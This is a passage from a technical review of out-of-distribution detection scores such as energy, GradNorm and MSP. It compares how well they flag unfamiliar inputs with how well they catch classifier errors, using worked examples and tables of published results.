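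Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, did test depth networks on unfamiliar scenes, but without the gradient score. They trained a second network to reconstruct the image from the depth network's features and used the reconstruction error as a score. These are AUROCs for a network trained on KITTI:

| OOD images | Flipping alone | Predicted variance | Dropout | Reconstruction error |
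|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 0.974 | 0.340 | 0.255 | 0.994 |
| Indian roads | 0.596 | 0.411 | 0.534 | 0.893 |
| Synthetic street scenes | 0.760 | 0.260 | 0.365 | 0.994 |

The predicted variance did worse than guessing on all three sets. The shift to synthetic scenes raised the relative depth error from 0.090 to 0.305, so a warning would have been useful. Reconstruction worked well partly because the second network reproduced the outlines of unfamiliar images but got their colours wrong. The method might do less well on a new scene with familiar colours.

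Pixelformer, one of the networks in the 2023 study, supplies the missing logits in another way. It divides the range of depths into bins, gives each bin a probability, and predicts the average depth weighted by these probabilities. Energy and GradNorm can both be computed for such a network, but Hornauer and colleagues didn't test either. With indoor training images and outdoor scenes as the OOD data, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.932 and flipping alone had 0.791.

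Bins make the scores computable, but neither score accounts for the order of the bins. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.5 each to depths of 3.0 and 3.1 metres at one pixel, and 0.5 each to depths of 2 and 9 metres at another. If the logits are the same apart from their order, both pixels have the same energy and the same GradNorm output factor, although the first prediction is precise and the second could be wrong by several metres. The variance of depth across the bins would distinguish the two pixels.

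## Whether better detection scores lead to better predictions

A post-hoc score leaves a model's predictions unchanged, so flagging an unfamiliar street scene doesn't make its predicted depths more accurate. The score can help only through what is done with the flagged inputs. A system can withhold its prediction (abstention), pass the input to a person or a better model (routing), or collect labels for such inputs and retrain (data selection). By contrast, energy fine-tuning and GReg change the model, so they can make its predictions better or worse even before anyone sets a threshold.

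### A better detector with worse results

Suppose a classifier receives 800 ID inputs and 200 OOD inputs. It gets 80 of the ID inputs wrong and all of the OOD inputs, since their true classes aren't among its options. Its error rate is 28%. The system can withhold 200 predictions, and two scores choose different ones:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs rejected | 120 | 140 |
| ID errors rejected | 60 | 6 |
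| Correct predictions rejected | 20 | 54 |
| Errors among the 800 accepted | 100 | 134 |
| Error rate after rejection | 12.5% | 16.75% |

At this threshold B is the better detector, because it flags more of the OOD inputs and fewer of the ID ones. But the model's predictions are wrong on only 6 of the 60 ID inputs B rejects, which is what would be expected from rejecting ID inputs at random. Score A rejects 80 ID inputs. OOD detection counts them all as false alarms, but the model's predictions are wrong on 60 of them, so rejecting those 60 helps the system.

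The order is the same when the 200 rejected cases go to a person. If that person gets 95% of them right, the overall error rate is 11.0% with A and 14.4% with B.

The example uses one threshold, but studies of selective prediction often report AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

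### Finding errors on familiar images

Many of a working system's errors are on ID inputs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested how well different scores find them. The AUROC here is the chance that a random correct prediction looks more familiar than a random wrong one, with no OOD inputs in the test:

| Network and data | MSP | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
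| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.901 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.747 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.892 | 0.820 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.849 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.810 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.780 | 0.757 |

Energy is 3 to 8 points worse than MSP, and ODIN is 7 to 18 points worse. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, AURC rises from 8.9% with MSP to 12.9% with energy and 16.8% with ODIN, although all three scores rank the same predictions. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet. They also confirmed that the OOD methods they tested detect OOD images, so broken implementations are unlikely to explain the pattern.

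They give much the same explanation as Paplhám and colleagues. The ideal rule for avoiding errors uses the true probability of the most likely class, but the ideal rule for detecting OOD inputs uses the ratio of ID density to OOD density. The two clusters used earlier to test the density argument, centred at 2 and −2 with variance 1, show how much these rules can differ. At $x=0$ both classes are equally likely, so any prediction is wrong half the time. At $x=6$ the ideal classifier is almost never wrong, but the ID density is about 800 times lower than at $x=0$. An ideal error detector therefore rejects $x=0$ before $x=6$. If OOD inputs are spread evenly along the line, an ideal OOD detector rejects $x=6$ first.

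OOD inputs can also fall between the classes, where both rules would reject them. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is why MSP is a decent baseline for both tasks.

Jaeger and colleagues, who found softmax confidence (MSP) best overall, did not test energy or GradNorm, but they did test the largest logit, which is usually close to the negative energy. With a convolutional network, the largest logit had a worse AURC than MSP on wildlife-camera photographs (9.0% against 6.2%), CIFAR-100 (8.8% against 7.0%) and corrupted CIFAR-100 images (31.2% against 28.9%). It had a better AURC (27.0% against 32.1%) when the failures were new classes from Tiny ImageNet, in a test that left out ID errors to focus on the new classes. On tissue slides with only two classes, the two scores had the same AURC to three digits, as expected from the algebra for two classes when the average logit is steady.

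Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem that can make MSP look worse than it is. When a classifier is very confident, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of its top probabilities to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank them. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for finding errors was 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit. Energy doesn't saturate this way, so rounding may explain part of any advantage it shows over MSP on a confident transformer.

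The energy score also detects errors in action recognition reasonably well. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 for it on four datasets.

### Errors and unfamiliar images together

A deployed classifier meets ID errors and OOD inputs together, and it should reject both. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured how well scores separate each kind from correct predictions. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes five times and tested it with nine OOD sets. The table gives average AUROCs, with the feature norm as a separate row because it is one of GradNorm's two factors:

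| Score | ID errors | OOD, average | OOD, similar ImageNet classes | OOD, cancer tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.856 | 0.949 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| GradNorm | 0.602 | 0.852 | 0.629 | 0.990 |
| Feature norm | 0.481 | 0.782 | 0.523 | 0.973 |

GradNorm is excellent at detecting tissue slides but close to useless at detecting wrong predictions on in-distribution (ID) images. On a DenseNet-121, its AUROC for ID errors was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The feature norm explains both results. It is very different for tissue slides than for ID images, but it is slightly worse than guessing at telling wrong predictions from right ones, so multiplying the probability term by it degrades the information in the probabilities.

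Energy's result is closer to the worked example. It is slightly better than MSP on the average OOD set and eight points worse on ID errors. Ordinary OOD tests hide this loss and can even reward it. If a share $e$ of the ID inputs are errors, the usual AUROC is

$$A_{\text{OOD}} = (1-e)\,A_{\text{correct}} + e\,A_{\text{error}},$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ compares OOD inputs with correct ID predictions and $A_{\text{error}}$ compares them with wrong ones. A score can raise the second term by making wrong predictions look more familiar.

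Suppose 19% of ID predictions are wrong, as they were for this ResNet-50, and two scores both have an $A_{\text{correct}}$ of 0.92. If $A_{\text{error}}$ is 0.50 for the first and 0.80 for the second, their usual AUROCs are 0.840 and 0.897. The second score's gain of nearly six points comes entirely from accepting wrong answers more readily.

Xia and Bouganis found that, with plant and animal photographs as the OOD set, energy beat MSP in the usual test but was no better at separating those photographs from correct predictions. Energy improved on MSP because it ranked ID errors closer to the correct predictions.

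### How common unfamiliar inputs have to be

Energy is worse at detecting errors but better at detecting some OOD inputs, so the choice depends on how often each occurs. Weighting the AUROCs in the last table gives a rough break-even point. Energy gains 1.1 points on the average OOD set and loses 8.4 on ID errors, so OOD images would have to make up about 89% of the inputs the system should reject. With an ID error rate of 19%, about 60% of all inputs would have to be OOD. If the OOD images were all tissue slides, 27% would be enough. If they were all from similar ImageNet classes, there would be no break-even point, because energy is worse in both columns.

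Xia and Bouganis varied the share of OOD images and got results that fit this. MSP was best when ID errors dominated. Energy did better than MSP when far-OOD images were common, but always did worse when the OOD images were closer to the training data. Changing the relative penalty for the two kinds of mistake had a similar effect.

The mix of groups within the data can also change which score is better. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) studies this for confidence scores. If two groups have the same error rate and the first makes up a share $w$ of the inputs, the overall AUROC is

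$$w^2A_{11} + w(1-w)(A_{12}+A_{21}) + (1-w)^2A_{22},$$

where $A_{ij}$ compares correct predictions from group $i$ with errors from group $j$. Suppose one score has an AUROC of 0.90 within each group but averages only 0.60 between groups, while a second score has 0.85 everywhere. With equal groups, the first gets 0.75 overall and the second 0.85. If one group makes up 95% of the inputs, the first gets 0.87 and is now ahead. A hospital with a different mix of patients could find that the published order of two scores is wrong for it, even if both behave exactly as before within each group.

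### Keeping MSP and adding a second score

MSP's advantage on errors doesn't make OOD scores useless, because a system can use both. SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, starts from MSP and lowers it sharply only when a second score is unusually low. With the feature norm as the second score, their formula and default settings amount to

$$\text{SIRC}(x) = -\big(1-\text{MSP}(x)\big)\big(1+e^{-(s(x)+3)}\big),$$

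where $s(x)$ is the number of standard deviations by which the input's feature norm exceeds the ID average. An input with an MSP of 0.9 and an average norm scores about −0.105. If its norm is five standard deviations below average, it scores −0.84, about the same as an input with an MSP of 0.2 and an average norm. For most ID inputs the second factor is close to 1, so MSP decides the ranking.

Combining MSP with the feature norm in SIRC raised the average OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 from 0.910 to 0.915, while the ability to find ID errors fell by less than 0.2 points. GradNorm, which uses nearly the same two quantities, reached only 0.852. SIRC reached 0.934 when it instead combined the entropy of the probabilities with the part of the features outside the main ID directions. The gains are modest but fairly consistent, though MSP alone was still better when nearly all the failures were ID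 errors.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) instead use two thresholds, one on an OOD score and one on MSP, and accept an input only if it passes both. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and the transformer DeiT-B on ImageNet. The table gives AURC on mixtures of ID and OOD images, counting every accepted OOD image as an error. The near and far columns use different OOD sets, so they aren't comparable.

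| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Energy | 20.6% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| ODIN | 22.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% | 19.2% |
| GradNorm | 32.2% | 51.9% | 53.2% | 45.4% |
| Energy and MSP, two thresholds | 19.8% | 34.2% | 24.1% | 9.8% |

Used alone, energy improves on MSP only with far-OOD images on CIFAR-100. GradNorm is much worse than MSP in every setting. The losses on ImageNet may partly reflect poor OOD detection rather than a conflict between detection and prediction, since energy also detected OOD images badly on one of Lee and Kang's transformers. CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images gives clearer evidence of a conflict. Energy detected these images slightly better than MSP in OpenOOD's tests with the same type of network, but here it leads to slightly worse selective predictions.

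Using two thresholds improves results clearly on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on ImageNet with DeiT-B. But the method cannot do worse than MSP in this table, because Li, Sha and colleagues pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage on the test data itself, and one option is to ignore the OOD score.

They also ran a fairer check, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then testing on handwritten digits. The OOD score was ReAct, which caps large activations. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are right against the share of ID inputs that the system answers correctly. F1 was 24.4 with MSP alone, 24.9 with ReAct alone and 26.0 with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9. Using a second score helped, but the gain was several times smaller than the loss from poorly placed thresholds.

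The most encouraging result comes from a stronger network, a large DINOv3 transformer. On ImageNet, adding ReAct to MSP reduced this network's AURC from 16.8% to 14.6% with near-OOD images and from 4.8% to 3.9% with far-OOD images. These figures again use the best thresholds for the test data, so they show an upper limit on the gain. The gains are still much larger than those on DeiT-B, and they suggest that a good detection score can improve selective predictions if it supplements MSP instead of replacing it.

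### What a perfect detector would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulate a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels, then count how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. In the worked example, it would reject all 200 OOD inputs but none of the 80 ID errors. It would therefore catch 71% of the errors and leave an error rate of 10%, which OOD detection could not reduce further.

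This test covered 27 combinations of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, with two networks for each. When the OOD images showed new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The median was lower still for changes in appearance and for adversarial images.

A perfect detector of changes in appearance also discards correct answers. One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on 80.4% after they doubled the images' brightness. Given 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of brightened images would withhold 804 correct answers along with 196 errors, and would still let through the 63 errors on ordinary images.

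Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, including MSP and energy, and found that they ranked differently at detecting OOD images than at catching errors. The benefit of ReAct, a method from OOD research, showed most clearly in the error tests, though. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies these ideas to camera-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection "at best, a rough proxy for actual model errors".

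A score can also help predictions without detecting OOD inputs. In the MOOD tests on materials, a detector that was almost at chance at identifying OOD materials still closed over a third of the gap between random and ideal abstention.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

The studies above judge detectors by a goal other than OOD detection itself, but Li, Lu and colleagues argue that common detectors are badly suited to that task too. As with the network trained on cats and dogs, a classifier learns only what separates its known classes. A score based on features then measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and a score based on logits measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source.

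An experiment with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features, supports the argument for features. Even the oracle confused some ImageNet images with new classes. With the largest network tested, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on a huge collection of images, more than 5% of the oracle's ranking was still wrong on a hard near-OOD set.

A larger share of the error came from not knowing which features to use. When Li, Lu and colleagues picked the feature directions that best revealed a given OOD set, the Mahalanobis score improved by over ten points on average. But with one transformer, the directions that helped most on one set made detection worse on two others, so a designer can't choose the best directions without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive.

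Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, four scores computed from logits (MSP, energy, the largest logit and entropy) had an average FPR95 of over 60%. None of these scores separated pictures of striped textures from ImageNet images, because the classifiers confidently gave the textures known labels.

The language test uses BART, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model classified 96.3% of the ID data correctly. On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, the logit scores, including energy, had an FPR95 above 95%, no better than a random score. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, their FPR95 was above 92%.

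QNLI is a better example than SNLI of a detector missing inputs that the model can't handle, because QNLI poses a different task from the one BART was trained on. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so a confident answer on it may well be correct. As with the review classifiers, a missed OOD input is harmful only if the prediction is wrong.

Replacing the classifier with a model of the data doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1. A density model that fits the ID data perfectly rates −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.855. A very bad model, centred far to the left of all the data, rates larger numbers as less familiar. Its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible result, because the OOD inputs happen to lie mostly to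 the right of the ID inputs.

The argument is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't show that detectors are useless. The oracle is linear, so a more flexible method might make fewer errors with the same features. The large transformer's oracle also ranked most pairs correctly, so its features contained much of the relevant information. Someone who can guess roughly what the OOD inputs will look like can use that information, as in the plant disease classifier with an extra class for outliers.

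Other papers offer support for treating detection as a goal in itself. Jaeger and colleagues, who criticise OOD tests for ignoring the classifier's errors, accept that an outlier label is the natural target in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier. A biologist looking for an unrecorded species in plankton images wants to find new classes, whatever label the classifier gives them. For that purpose, OOD detection performance is the relevant measure, and a poor AURC does not count against a method.

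### Training with energy and the accuracy of predictions

The table compares the accuracy of models after energy-based training with that of the same kind of model without the added energy terms, in percentage points:

| Added training | Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | +0.3 |
| Energy fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | −0.5 |
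| Energy fine-tuning, Sharifi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | −6.7 |
| GReg | CIFAR-10 | −5.3 |
| GReg+ | CIFAR-10 | −11.8 |
| NodeSafe | Twitch users | +1.4 |
| NodeSafe | Dated scientific papers | −2.2 |

The two results for energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 differ by seven points, so the details of training seem to matter more than the penalty's general form. GReg lost less accuracy than energy fine-tuning in the same experiment, which is mild evidence that its gradient penalty helps preserve accuracy there.

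There is little theoretical reason to expect a smoother energy to give better predictions. Adding $c(x) = E(x) - m$ to every logit, where $m$ is a constant, makes the energy equal to $m$ for every input, so its gradient is zero everywhere, but changes no predictions. A perfectly flat energy is therefore compatible with any class boundaries, good or bad. In a real network the penalty can still affect predictions, because the same weights produce both the energy and the differences between logits, but only experiments can show whether it makes them better or worse.

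In the plant disease study, energy fine-tuning made the classifier slightly less accurate, but the classifier also accepted far fewer unfamiliar photographs. If we treat balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy, the gain outweighs the loss once more than about 1.4% of the photographs show flowers. This is the clearest case in which energy-based training would give people fewer wrong answers, provided that the unfamiliar photographs are as easy to detect as flowers.

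Outlier exposure, the older alternative, has a similar drawback. Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points on three networks and made errors on CIFAR-100 slightly harder to find. Li, Lu and colleagues report that it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than ten points on familiar classes with a changed appearance. They argue that training a model to be unsure about a wide range of images also makes it unsure about unusual images of known classes. Energy fine-tuning can in principle avoid this because the logits can shift freely, but Li, Lu and colleagues didn't test it.

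Other changes to training do not always improve accuracy, detection and error-finding together. Li, Sha and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 77.8%, and detection of handwritten digits improved with one of the OOD scores. But the classifier became worse at ranking its own errors, and AURC with MSP rose from 20.2% to 25.8% on the near-OOD mixture.

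Their own training recipe, SURE+, did better on both. It combines blended and distorted images with methods that make training more stable, without an energy penalty or auxiliary outliers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 81.7%, and AURC with MSP alone fell to 17.3% on the near-OOD mixture and from 36.8% to 31.4% on the far-OOD one. Adding the best of the OOD scores to the original classifier gave 19.6% and 31.3%, so better training clearly beat the best detection score on near-OOD images and nearly matched it on far-OOD images.

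Outside image classification, there appears to be no direct test of GReg's penalty that reports task accuracy with and without it. NodeSafe's mixed results on graphs come closest. A useful experiment would train the same text, sensor or tabular classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, with energy fine-tuning and with GReg, using the same auxiliary outliers and several random seeds. It would measure accuracy on familiar inputs and on inputs of known classes from a new source, as well as AURC on a mixture with a realistic share of OOD inputs.
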